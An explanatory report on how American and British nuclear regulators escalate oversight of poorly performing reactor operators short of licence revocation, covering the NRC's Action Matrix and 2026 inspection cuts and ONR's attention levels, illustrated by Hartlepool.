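# How nuclear regulators deal with declining operators without revoking their licences

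## What an operating licence permits and what its withdrawal would leave behind

A nuclear power plant runs under a licence from a national safety regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States or the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Great Britain. The licence holder, or licensee, is responsible for the plant's safety. Both regulators can revoke a licence, but they almost never do so for poor performance. When a plant's safety declines, they inspect it more, require its owner to make repairs and, if necessary, keep the reactor shut until they approve a restart. They avoid revocation partly because of what a licence is and what remains on the site after it is withdrawn.

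An operating licence allows a company to run a reactor and imposes duties on it. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody in Britain may install or operate a reactor unless a site licence is in force. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the licence goes to one named company for one defined site. The company cannot transfer it, and it can last from construction to the end of clean-up. ONR typically attaches 36 standard conditions. Most of them set a goal and let the licensee decide how to meet it, but they also give ONR routine control over the site. ONR can approve an arrangement, which the licensee then cannot change without further approval, or set a hold point beyond which work needs its consent. The licensee must also have insurance, or some other approved cover, against claims for injury and damage. Its liability is strict, meaning that a claimant need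 not prove fault.

The American licence works in much the same way, but with a time limit. The NRC issues it after finding that the finished plant conforms to the application and will comply with the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's rules. A first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. Section 187 of the Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, makes the terms of every licence subject to change when Congress amends the Act or the NRC amends its rules. The holder therefore has no right to keep its original terms, although a separate rule limits when the NRC may impose new requirements, known as backfits, on an existing plant.

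### The hazard after shutdown

Inserting the control rods ends a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments of split atoms inside it go on decaying, whatever the operator does. This decay heat is about 6 per cent of the reactor's full thermal power just after shutdown, roughly 1 per cent an hour later and about half a per cent after a day. A big reactor produces some 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so a day after shutdown it still makes around 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. Somebody has to keep replacing or cooling that water. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and the fuel in all three melted.

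The hazard falls slowly. Operators move used fuel from the reactor to a deep pool, where it usually has to cool for several years before they can put it into dry casks. The United States has no permanent repository for spent fuel, so most of it stays at the plants that produced it. The reactor vessel and the pipework around it are also radioactive, and dismantling them safely can take decades. All of this requires guards, pumps, instruments, trained staff and money, whether or not the plant is allowed to generate electricity.

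### Five acts that are easy to confuse

Regulators can intervene in a licence in several ways, but only revocation ends it for cause. News reports tend to confuse these interventions with one another.

| Act | Effect on the reactor | Effect on the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Modification | It may keep running, on changed terms | It continues with the new terms |
| Suspension | Some or all licensed activity halts | It continues to exist, and the activity may resume when the regulator lifts the suspension |
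| Shutdown order | It stops, or stays stopped | It stays in place with its duties |
| Refusal of renewal | It stops when the term runs out | Permission to operate lapses; in the United States the duty to look after the plant continues |
| Revocation | It stops, unless a new licensee or the government takes over | It ends |

Suspension and shutdown orders overlap in practice, since suspending the authority to operate also stops the reactor. American procedure has no separate category for shutdown orders, but the NRC can issue one under its general power to take "such other action as may be proper".

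British regulators cannot refuse to renew an operating licence, because British licences have no expiry date. In the United States, refusing renewal does not by itself end the licence. Under an NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.51(b), the licence of a permanently closed plant stays in effect past its expiry date until the NRC terminates it in writing. Until then, the owner may not run the reactor but must still keep the spent fuel safe and decommission the plant.

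In Britain, ONR revokes licences fairly routinely for reasons unrelated to misconduct. If a site changes owner, ONR grants a new licence and revokes the old one at the same time. When a site is clean, the licensee usually applies for the revocation. The model revocation notice in ONR's *The Delicensing Process for Existing Licensed Nuclear Sites* (2022) includes a declaration that radiation on the site no longer poses any danger, which a regulator could hardly sign for a plant it was closing because of bad management. From here on, this report uses "revocation" to mean ending a licence for cause.

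### The American grounds for revocation

The governing rule is 10 CFR 50.100, the NRC's *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause*. It follows section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act closely, and it allows the NRC to revoke, suspend or modify a licence on any of these grounds:

- a material false statement in the application or in a supporting statement of fact;
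- conditions that would justify refusing the licence if the owner were applying for it today, whether they come to light through a report, a record, an inspection or "other means";
- failure to build or operate the plant in line with the permit or licence;
- violation of the Act, or of any NRC regulation, licence term or order.

The ground about refusing an original application is the broadest. Apart from three listed provisions, it turns the test for getting a licence into a test for keeping one. An applicant that could not show a competent organisation or adequate safety systems would not get a licence, so a licensee whose inspections reveal the same weakness is open to revocation, even if it has broken no particular rule. The violation ground is also broad, because it sets no threshold of seriousness. Read literally, it would cover a breach too minor for anyone to consider closing a plant.

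So narrow grounds cannot explain why revocation is rare. The NRC could find grounds against many plants at some time in their lives, but the rule says only that a licence "may" be revoked, so the NRC can choose a milder response. The rule also allows it to act against a licence "in whole or in part", which would seem to let it withdraw the authority to run a reactor while leaving in force the part under which the owner holds and looks after the fuel. Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing framework for reactors, keeps nearly the same grounds, as CustomsMobile's *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses and approvals for cause* shows.

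British law lists no grounds for revocation. *Revocation and surrender of licences* (2020), the current section 5 of the 1965 Act, allows the authority to revoke a licence "at any time", but requires it to consult the environmental regulator first.

### Notice, hearing and orders that take effect at once

The NRC generally has to warn a licensee before it starts proceedings to revoke a licence. Section 186 of the Act applies a general rule of American administrative law, 5 U.S.C. 558(c), which requires an agency to give the licensee written notice of the facts and a chance to show that it complies, or to start complying. The agency need not do so if the conduct was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The NRC's rule for licences to hold nuclear material, in FindLaw's *Modification and revocation of licenses*, has almost the same wording. The requirement steers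 cases towards repair, because an owner that fixes the problem after the warning removes much of the case for revocation before proceedings begin.

The formal steps are in Subpart B of 10 CFR Part 2, *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order, or for Modification, Suspension, or Revocation* (eCFR). The NRC may begin with a notice of violation, which can require a written explanation and a date for full compliance. To help decide whether an order is justified, it may also send a demand for information, which the licensee must answer under oath. The order must state the alleged violations or hazardous conditions, the action the NRC proposes and the date it takes effect. The licensee normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each charge, and may demand a hearing. Anyone else the order may adversely affect can also request one.

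The NRC may make an order effective immediately, before any hearing, if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful. The licensee can ask the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, to set aside the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The licensee must first offer some evidence for this. The NRC's staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports acting at once. The presiding officer cannot pause the order while considering the motion, and even a ruling in the licensee's favour has no effect until the Commission has reviewed it.

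These rules apply to revocations as well as to lesser orders, so the NRC could legally revoke a licence with immediate effect. It seems to have little reason to, because an immediately effective suspension or shutdown order stops the reactor just as fast and leaves the owner responsible for everything on the site. The dispute over whether the owner should ever run the plant again can then take as long as necessary.

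A licensee can also consent to an order. It then gives up its right to a hearing and to later court review of whatever it has agreed to, and the order is as binding as one made after a hearing. If the licensee consents, the NRC also does not have to follow the backfit rule, which otherwise applies when an order changing a licence would impose new requirements on an existing plant. Consent can save both sides a good deal of time.

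Under section 2.206, any person may ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The responsible office director must either open a proceeding or explain in writing why not. The Commission may review a refusal on its own initiative within 25 days, but it accepts no appeal from the person who asked.

Some of this may soon change. The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order on nuclear regulation, and in September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put the scale at 47 regulations and 27 rulemakings. The proposals listed that month in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) include a revision of how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. In October the NRC also set faster timetables for contested hearings, which had often taken several years, and now aims to complete most in about a year. However, *NRC Finalizes Contested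 Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes that rule as concerning licence applications.

### Running a plant after its licence has gone

Congress foresaw in 1954 that the public might need a plant whose owner had lost the right to run it, and section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act covers that case. The NRC's corresponding rule is 10 CFR 50.102, *Commission order for operation after revocation*. If the Commission finds, after revoking a licence, that "the public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep operating, it consults the federal or state agency with jurisdiction. It can then order that somebody take possession of the plant and operate it until the need ends or a new operating licence takes effect. The government must pay the owner just compensation for the use of the plant.

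A second trigger is the needs of the government's own "production program". It dates from when the Atomic Energy Commission both regulated reactors and made material for nuclear weapons. Under the present rule, "the Department", today the Department of Energy, judges those needs.

Under Section 186, when the Commission revokes a licence it may immediately retake all the special nuclear material the licensee holds (plutonium and enriched uranium, so in practice the fuel). In cases of extreme importance to national defence or to public health and safety, it may recapture the material, or enter the plant and operate it, before following the usual administrative procedures. FindLaw's *Modification, revocation, and suspension of license* contains a similar power over nuclear material in stored spent fuel. A separate rule, eCFR's *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*, lets the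 Commission suspend licences and order plants to run, but only if Congress has declared a war or national emergency and the common defence requires it.

The Commission does not appear ever to have used section 188 to run a commercial power reactor. It has had little occasion to, because it must first revoke a licence. It is also unclear how the power would work. Congress did not specify who would take possession, and the NRC operates no reactors of its own. Most of the people who know a particular plant's control room work for the company that has just lost the licence. The most likely arrangement would put another utility in charge of much the same workforce, and the NRC would then be answerable for a plant whose safety it also had to judge.

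### Responsibility after revocation in Britain

The British statute deals with the same problem by keeping hold of the old licensee. Section 5 of the 1965 Act defines a "period of responsibility" that begins when the authority grants the licence and can outlast it. Normally it ends on the earliest of three dates:

- the authority gives written notice that, in its opinion, there is no longer any danger from ionising radiation from anything on the site;
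- the authority grants a new licence for the site, to the same company or another;
- the Crown uses or occupies the site, and the site no longer needs a licence.

Neither revocation nor voluntary surrender of a licence ends the licensee's period of responsibility. A company that loses its licence while fuel remains on the site stays responsible. ONR can direct it to take steps to prevent, or give warning of, injury or damage from radiation, and disobeying such a direction is a crime that carries up to two years in prison in England, Wales and Scotland. Liability to third parties lasts even longer, since people can bring claims up to 30 years after the event that harmed them. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* (1965), as Parliament first passed it, already extended the period of responsibility beyond revocation or surrender.

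Even so, ONR discourages anyone from removing a licence before the danger has gone, because directions give it "reduced and less flexible regulatory control" compared with licence conditions. ONR doubts that it could reimpose all 36 conditions by direction, and directions under section 5 cannot deal with ordinary workplace hazards because the section covers only radiation. If ONR revoked the licence of a badly run plant, it would therefore have less control over the company when it had most reason to want more. The government also plans to end the right to give up a licence unconditionally, which ONR expects to happen when section 303 of the Energy Act 2023 comes into force.

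Sections 186 to 188 of the American Act let the government take the fuel or the plant, but they contain no equivalent of the period of responsibility. The NRC can still issue orders to any person within its jurisdiction, probably including a former licensee that still has nuclear fuel.

In both countries, establishing the legal duty is easier than making sure someone can carry it out. Revocation ends the operator's permission to run the plant, and with it the income from selling electricity, but the fuel still needs cooling and guarding without interruption. A former licensee may still owe the duty but be unable to pay the staff who do the work. Before revoking a licence, a regulator has to settle who will hold the fuel, who will employ the staff and who will owe the duties.

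## How the US regulator grades a reactor and raises its oversight

Since 2000, the NRC has used its Reactor Oversight Process to act on declining US plants long before closure comes up. The NRC places every operating reactor in one of five columns of a table, the Action Matrix, according to the plant's recent performance. The column determines how much extra inspection the plant gets, how senior an official meets its owner and which orders the NRC considers. The rules are in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), chapter 0305 of the NRC's inspection manual. The NRC reissued the chapter on 14 May 2026, and a plant now needs a worse record to be placed in the more serious columns.

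### Findings, indicators and colours

The NRC grades plants on inspection findings and performance indicators. An inspection finding is a shortcoming in the licensee's performance, which the NRC rates by its significance for safety or security. A performance indicator is a statistic, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, that the licensee reports every quarter. Both get a colour: green for very low significance, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. These descriptions became milder this year. In the previous edition, white meant "low-to-moderate" and yellow meant "substantial".

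Each finding or indicator belongs to one of seven areas that the NRC calls cornerstones. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) lists them: events that could start an accident, the systems that would respond to one, the barriers that contain radioactive material, emergency preparedness, radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and protection against sabotage. The NRC bases at least two resident inspectors at each plant and sends specialists from its regional offices for particular inspections.

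The regional office reviews every plant each quarter, normally within five weeks of the quarter's end. A finding worse than green stays in the matrix until the licensee passes a supplemental inspection, which is added to the routine programme because of that finding. If the licensee appeals, the finding still counts until the NRC changes its colour in writing. If a white indicator returns to green before the inspection, the NRC opens a white finding to replace it in the matrix.

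### The five columns

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Supplemental inspection | Who meets the owner | How the plant gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than green, apart from white findings the licensee made itself | None | No special meeting | Not applicable |
| 2 | One or more other whites | Procedure 95001 | A branch chief or division director | It passes the inspection |
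| 3 | One yellow | Procedure 95002 | The regional administrator | It passes the inspection |
| 4 | Two or more yellows, or one red | Procedure 95003 | The NRC's executive director, and separately the Commission | It passes the inspection and completes the actions in a confirmatory action letter |
| 5 | The NRC judges performance unacceptable | The special process for plants already shut | The executive director and the Commission | The NRC approves a restart |

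The inspections get broader from one column to the next. Under procedure 95001, inspectors check whether the licensee has correctly identified the cause of the problem. Under 95002, they also assess for themselves how far the problem extends. If they conclude that a poor safety culture contributed and the licensee missed this, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment of that culture. A licensee that stays in Column 3 for three years may have to explain itself to the Commission.

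Column 4 is much more demanding. The licensee should commission outsiders to assess its safety culture and meet the Commission within about six months. Inspectors using procedure 95003 examine the breadth and depth of the plant's problems, and either assess its safety culture themselves or check the outsiders' work. The NRC then issues a confirmatory action letter, which records what the licensee has agreed to do but has much less legal force than an order. The plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors confirm that the licensee has done those things, even if every finding that put the plant there has closed. The NRC expects real improvement to take longer than "several quarters". For up to two years after the plant leaves Column 4, the NRC's regional office may keep some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of inspection.

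The letter is the only regulatory action the NRC must take in Column 4. The NRC may also demand information under oath or issue an order, "up to and including a plant shutdown", but under the manual these steps are not mandatory. Each quarter the region must consider whether to go further and record its decision. Poor results therefore lead automatically to more inspection, meetings at a more senior level and a letter, but NRC managers decide whether to take any step that would compel the owner to act.

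Column 5 has no colour threshold. The NRC uses it when it lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public, for example after repeated serious violations or a pattern of managers failing to stop earlier problems from recurring. A plant would normally pass through Column 4 first, but doesn't have to. Column 5 is the only part of the matrix that mentions revocation, in the entry "Order to modify, suspend, or revoke license". The accompanying instructions commit the NRC to nothing stronger than a shutdown order. They then set out another safety-culture assessment and a meeting about what the owner must do before the plant can run again. The NRC therefore plans for the plant to recover under the same licence even in the worst column.

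The NRC does not appear ever to have placed a reactor in Column 5. One reason is that badly performing plants have usually shut down before the NRC had to decide whether to put them there. The NRC can then move a plant into its process for shut reactors without declaring the plant's performance unacceptable, provided something such as an order already prevents a restart. It did this with Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002 and Fort Calhoun in Nebraska in 2011. But according to the manual, a plant that shuts down voluntarily can still go into Column 5.

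In rare cases the NRC may respond more or less strongly than a plant's column requires. Its executive director must approve each deviation and inform the Commission, and the NRC publishes the reasons. A deviation does not move the plant to a different column.

### How a closed finding can still count

An example in the manual shows how strictly the NRC counts findings. A plant starts the year in Column 3 because of one yellow finding. Halfway through the first quarter, it passes its supplemental inspection and the finding closes. In March, a different team of inspectors finishes a visit and tells the owner about an apparent violation that may be worse than green. Near the end of June, the NRC decides that this one is yellow too.

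A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors reported it to the owner, so the second yellow finding counts from 1 January. The first counted until mid-February. The plant therefore counts as having had two yellow findings at once for about six weeks, although the first had closed before inspectors reported the second. Two yellow findings put a plant in Column 4, so the NRC moves it there with effect from 1 January, schedules a 95003 inspection and keeps it there until it meets the conditions for leaving.

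The outcome depends on the date of one meeting. If the second team had reported its concern in early April, the finding would have counted only from 1 April, so the two yellows would not have overlapped and the plant would have gone no higher than Column 3.

Counting whole quarters prevents an owner from escaping Column 4 by closing one serious finding shortly before the next arrives, but it does not speed up the response. In the example, the inspectors raise the problem in March and the NRC decides its colour in June, so the broader inspection comes at least three months after the warning. To recover some time, the manual suggests doing a 95003 inspection in phases, starting with the main areas of concern to judge whether the plant should keep running.

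### Higher thresholds since 2026

Until this year, white inputs alone could move a plant into closer oversight. Under the October 2024 text of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, three whites in one cornerstone or across related cornerstones put a plant in Column 3. Such a plant could later reach Column 4 without ever having had a yellow. Now only a yellow leads to Column 3, and only a red or several yellows lead to Column 4. White findings that the licensee identifies itself no longer count, though inspectors still check the repairs.

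Applying both sets of rules to the same plants shows how much has changed:

| The plant's record | Under the 2024 text | Under the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Three whites in one cornerstone, none found by the licensee | Column 3, procedure 95002 | Column 2, procedure 95001 |
| The same three findings, all made by the licensee | Column 3, procedure 95002 | Column 1, checked in a routine inspection |
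| Three whites in each of two cornerstones, none found by the licensee | Column 4, procedure 95003 | Column 2, procedure 95001 |
| One yellow and one white, open together for more than five quarters | Column 4, procedure 95003 | Column 3, procedure 95002 |
| Two yellows at once, or one red | Column 4, procedure 95003 | Column 4, procedure 95003 |

A plant with three whites in one cornerstone must still look for a common cause behind them. But it no longer has to meet the regional administrator, and inspectors no longer have to assess for themselves how far the trouble extends. The new criteria also removed the repetitive route into Column 4, but the column is still called "Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone", and a paragraph on quarterly reviews still refers to plants entering it by that route.

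In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), the staff justified the changes by arguing that whites are of limited significance and that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating them since 2015. Only two plants had entered Column 3 for any reason since 2016. This shows that the old rule had little effect in that decade, but it is a weak reason to drop it. A rule that no plant triggers takes little effort to keep, and this one was meant to catch a kind of decline that had become uncommon.

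A better argument for ignoring white findings that licensees identify themselves is that penalising owners for faults they uncover gives them less reason to look. The staff estimated that licensees had identified about a fifth of the white findings of the previous ten years. The drawback is that a plant in Column 1 can now have findings worse than green.

The Commission approved both changes in January. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners disapproved some part of the staff's paper. The paper also covered other matters, such as operator examinations, so the tally does not show how many opposed the new thresholds. In the NRC's accompanying *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission told the staff that any later cuts to inspection must still allow the NRC to identify declines "as early as possible".

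### Fewer inspection hours

Those cuts followed within weeks. In February the NRC staff proposed reducing baseline inspection, which every plant receives whatever its column, by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site to 1,245. The annual total had fallen by only about 7 per cent between 2000 and the start of the review. Emergency preparedness would lose 56 per cent of its hours, security 48 per cent, radiation protection 36 per cent and reactor safety 30 per cent. Some of the reduction dates from July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of the average.

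The staff's main reason was that the industry had improved far more than inspection had shrunk. Events that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage had become about 60 per cent less frequent since 2000. Since 2020, sudden reactor shutdowns had happened at about half the rate of the programme's first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. The average yearly number of findings worse than green had been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than before, though the NRC had also changed how it rated security findings. Congress and President Trump had also told the agency to make its oversight more efficient. The staff conceded that they could not tell from these trends exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

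They also found that some inspections produced few significant findings. In ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure that tests whether licensees find and fix their own problems. Only 12 were white, and none of those came from the large team inspection held every two years.

The Commission approved the plan on 25 March with some changes. It kept that team inspection, but with fewer people and only every three years, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the second of this year's memoranda with that title. It also set the new 175-hour engineering inspection at every three years, rather than every year as the staff had proposed. The adopted programme therefore probably does not total exactly 1,245 hours, though the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* and Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) both still gave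 the 38 per cent figure after the vote.

Little is public about what inspectors think. Before the vote, Ella Nilsen's CNN article *Trump has undermined the agency…* (2026) quoted one unnamed NRC employee, who said that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but feared that inspectors would overlook things and that more staff would leave. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Fukushima, where the regulator had relied on the operator to inspect itself. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, thought a reduction could be reasonable if the NRC carefully checked the results. An NRC spokesman, Scott Burnell, replied that performance had steadily improved and that the agency could adjust the hours again.

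At least one person at the NRC formally objected to a related change in how inspectors record small problems, but the agency has not published the objection. The staff's own list of disadvantages includes the possibility that inspectors will miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice early signs of declining safety.

The NRC's figures are mixed on where cuts to inspection hours are safest. Of the 84 findings worse than green that NRC staff reviewed from 2015 to 2024, about two thirds were found because something went wrong, or through follow-up work and the resident inspectors' annual checks. This suggests that many scheduled reactor-safety inspections added little. The other third, roughly 29 findings, came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety, which are losing a larger share of their hours than reactor-safety inspections.

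In 2025 the NRC staff had intended to develop better performance indicators first, and then reduce inspection in the areas those indicators covered. They dropped a wholesale revision of the indicators after industry representatives said the NRC already had access to suitable plant data. The inspection cuts went ahead, and the staff now plan to review the existing indicators one at a time.

### The Watch List and the problem of late detection

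The Action Matrix is part of a system designed to replace one in which senior managers decided plant by plant when to step in. From 1986 they met twice a year and put the plants that worried them on a Watch List, which brought bad publicity and could bring more inspection. *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the NRC had listed 41 plants in 11 years, or 37 per cent of all the plants in the country. Two reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama had been on the list for ten years.

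The NRC often listed plants far too late. It knew that about half of them were poor performers long before it listed them. NRC managers discussed the Salem plant in New Jersey for years but listed it only after its owner had shut it down. They never listed Cooper, in Nebraska, although safety problems had closed it for nine months in 1994 and 1995. The NRC had no precise criteria for listing a plant. The consultants Arthur Andersen identified ten unlisted plants with performance indicators similar to those of listed ones.

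GAO concluded that the NRC tolerated known problems because it trusted the plants' backup systems and believed their owners' promises. The NRC eventually required 43 repairs before Salem could restart, and all but five of the faults had been present while the plant was running. At Millstone in Connecticut in 1993, workers tried about 30 times over 74 days to stop a leak in a high-pressure steam line without shutting down the reactor. The NRC's senior resident inspector recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled the inspector because they saw no regulatory basis for it.

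The Action Matrix is a good remedy for this kind of delay. Once the NRC has rated a finding, nobody has to agree to put the plant on a list, and a new improvement plan cannot keep it off. The thresholds are public, so outsiders can check whether the NRC has followed them. NRC managers still have discretion over the colour of a finding and over any order, but they can no longer discuss a plant for three or four years without assigning it to a column of the matrix.

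A better list would not have caught the decline at some other plants. In 1996 the NRC discovered that Millstone had been operating outside its approved design for many years. The resident inspectors had not known how serious this was, and the NRC's chairman admitted that the agency had stopped inspecting plants against their designs too early. The Action Matrix has the same limit, since it can respond only to faults that someone has found.

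The cut to engineering inspections matters most, because they are the ones meant to uncover hidden design faults. They previously averaged 280 hours a year at each site. A 175-hour inspection every three years averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80 per cent. The NRC's staff consider this acceptable because plants now modify their designs less often and earlier inspections have already covered many of the same areas. However, the NRC regretted neglecting this type of inspection at Millstone.

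Slow decline through many small problems may also become harder to detect. In 1995 the NRC blamed Salem's worsening performance on "repetitive equipment problems and personnel errors". The NRC now looks for such patterns by counting findings with similar causes, and it still flags a plant that has 20 findings involving human performance in a year, or 12 involving a failure to find and fix problems. But it has dropped a more sensitive test, which required only six findings with the same specific cause. Inspectors will also record fewer minor findings, because the new criteria generally require an actual effect on the plant or its protection. The staff acknowledged that this could affect the search for patterns, and in January the Commission asked them to reconsider the thresholds.

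The resident inspectors are the best remaining safeguard, since they see the plant every day and can notice trouble that no scheduled inspection would cover. They will also take over some work from the regional specialists. However, the NRC reported that seven resident offices were less than 90 per cent staffed in 2025, an improvement on earlier years.

The lost inspection hours will probably make little difference to faults that are obvious when they happen, such as a pump failure or an unexpected reactor shutdown. They are more likely to delay the discovery of a design error or of a gradual slip in management standards. It is too early for evidence either way, and the staff aim to complete a review of the changes by December 2028. The Commission has said that it could readjust the programme after "a significant decline in safety performance", although baseline inspection is partly meant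 to detect a decline before it becomes significant.

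## Special attention to weak operators in Britain, Sweden, France and Canada

The British regulator, ONR, also decides each year which sites need extra attention, but it relies on its inspectors' judgement instead of numerical triggers. It puts each site at one of three levels: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. The current rules are in its *Framework for the assignment of regulatory attention levels*, which it substantially rewrote in August 2026. The British press sometimes calls the raised levels "special measures", as in Wilkinson and Kumar's *Hartlepool Nuclear Power plant comes under special measures* (2026). The levels have no legal force of their own, and a site at the highest level keeps its licence and may continue to run.

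### How ONR sets the level

ONR judges a site separately on nuclear safety, workplace health and safety, security, transport and safeguards (accounting for nuclear material). Workplace health and safety, often called conventional health and safety, covers dangers found on any industrial site, such as falls, burns and fire. A safety case is the licensee's documented argument that its plant is safe. The criteria for the two kinds of safety are as follows.

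| Level | Nuclear safety | Workplace health and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The licensee manages its risks well under an adequate, up-to-date safety case, and ONR has not had to take formal enforcement action repeatedly | Managers lead visibly on safety and concentrate on the significant risks, again without repeated enforcement |
| Enhanced | Rising risk, recent enforcement, complex technical questions, or safety problems that are new or long-standing | Managers who mostly react to ONR, declining performance, weak monitoring, or repeated failure to deliver agreed improvements |
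| Significantly enhanced | The same factors, plus a sustained failure to fix old problems despite enhanced attention, or a decision by ONR to reduce hazards faster | The same factors, plus a sustained failure to respond to enhanced attention, repeated failures of leadership, or weak management systems that lead to repeated serious events |

The process starts in October. The site's nominated inspector usually drafts the rating with colleagues who lead on security and other subjects. For nuclear safety they consider 17 indicators, including enforcement action, the state of the safety case, decision-making and whether the licensee has made the improvements it agreed to. The inspectors must support their comments with evidence, but they don't use a formula to derive the overall level from the indicators.

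A head of regulation checks the draft. In January a director reviews every proposal for a raised level, and in February ONR's regulatory leadership team compares ratings across the organisation. Licensees get the final result in March, although inspectors may tell them the proposed level earlier. ONR can also change a level during the year.

A raised attention level normally leads to an improvement plan, which the licensee writes and ONR oversees. ONR tracks specific shortfalls as "regulatory issues", graded from 1 (the most serious) to 4, and reports progress on the top two grades to senior officials. It may also change its meetings with the licensee or its inspection plans, and can even drop planned inspection work that would distract the site from fixing its problems. It can still use its enforcement powers at any point.

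### Judgement compared with numerical triggers

Outsiders can check a plant's column in the NRC's Action Matrix, but no published rule lets them check ONR's rating of a British site. ONR's framework does not define how many enforcement notices make a "repeated history" or how long a failure must last to be "sustained". Outsiders therefore cannot check whether ONR was right to keep the Sizewell B power station at routine attention, though it may well have been. In its *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025), ONR judged part of EDF's periodic safety review of the station inadequate, but did not raise the attention level because the shortfalls were not serious enough to prevent the station from operating.

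ONR can act on problems that no American threshold covers, such as poor leadership, a loss of experienced staff or a run of small events, before any one of them becomes serious. The NRC gave up some of this ability in 2026, when it stopped moving plants into Column 3 for accumulating white findings. ONR can also take account of how dangerous a site is. Several parts of Sellafield, the nuclear waste and fuel site in north-west England, are at the highest level of attention, partly because ONR wants old ponds and silos emptied sooner. The disadvantage is that the same label can describe a badly run plant or a hazardous one whose managers are doing a reasonable job.

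ONR's method is closer to the NRC's old Watch List, but it has written criteria and several rounds of review. A director must review every proposal for a raised attention level, but need only review routine ratings if he or she asks for a sample. Inspectors may also rate an indicator as routine when they have collected no evidence on it. Both rules make ONR more likely to overlook a declining site than to raise the level of a sound one by mistake.

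### Hartlepool, 2025 to 2026

Hartlepool is an EDF power station in north-east England with two gas-cooled reactors that started generating in 1983. In April 2025, ONR announced that it had raised the station from routine to enhanced attention that spring. According to ONR's *Nuclear site moved into enhanced regulatory attention*, it was concerned about conventional health and safety, the number of incidents on the site and the production of nuclear safety cases. EDF had already submitted an improvement plan, and ONR was confident that it would deal with these concerns.

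ONR was too optimistic. In May 2025 it served EDF with an improvement notice, a legal order to correct a breach, after a defective light fitting burned a scaffolder's neck. An ONR official said EDF had identified the fault four months before the accident (The Construction Index, *EDF served notice for safety failing at nuclear plant*, 2025). ONR served another notice in August, after a release from a steam valve damaged a worker's hearing (Pashby, *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*, 2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that a third followed in January 2026, after pressurised hydraulic oil hit two technicians, but ONR's site report for that quarter lists no enforcement notices. All three notices concerned workplace safety.

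The most serious inspection result, however, concerned how EDF managed the plant. Inspectors visited in December 2025, during a long unplanned shutdown of both reactors. ONR's *Hartlepool* (2026) records a red rating ("demand improvement") for the station's management systems, amber ratings for maintenance, supervision of operations and the handling of incidents, and a green rating for compliance with the main workplace safety law.

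The site inspector described a station weakened by staff turnover, changes of senior managers, long outages, ageing equipment and the extension of its working life. Staff had lost knowledge and experience. Managers had not shown that they were controlling the resulting risks, and the inspector found "no demonstrably adequate risk assessment". EDF had so many improvement plans that the inspector told it to cut them to one it had the time and people to carry out. A separate record, also titled *Hartlepool* (2026), shows that inspectors gave the station's emergency arrangements an amber rating in February 2026.

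On 24 March ONR raised Hartlepool to significantly enhanced attention. *Nuclear site moved into significantly-enhanced regulatory attention* lists the reasons as conventional health and safety, the number of incidents and the delivery of agreed improvements. It omits safety cases, which had been on the earlier list, and the red rating. Workers had been injured, but three months earlier the inspectors had found the worst failings in the systems that EDF uses to control nuclear risks. The announcement could easily have led readers to conclude that injuries were Hartlepool's main problem.

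ONR said on both occasions that the station remained safe to operate. In its view, a higher attention level "indicates the additional effort required for ONR to gain such confidence", so a plant can be at a higher level and still be safe enough to run. ONR added a second experienced inspector at the site and called the station's managers to a meeting to account for their performance.

But it also suspended the formal safety inspections it had planned until July. In its site report for January to March, ONR (2026) explained that this would let Hartlepool concentrate on its improvement plan and on returning to service. *Hartlepool inspection ID 52920* (ONR, 2026) records that an inspector had already examined the seawater cooling systems and found no major nuclear safety shortfalls, but left the inspection unrated for a similar reason. An American plant in Column 4 would have received the NRC's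 broadest supplemental inspection. ONR's choice makes sense for a station with too many plans and too few experienced staff, and two inspectors who attend meetings and watch work in progress may learn more than a visiting team. But it left ONR with fewer formal results to support its judgement that the plant was safe, when it had already found that judgement harder to make.

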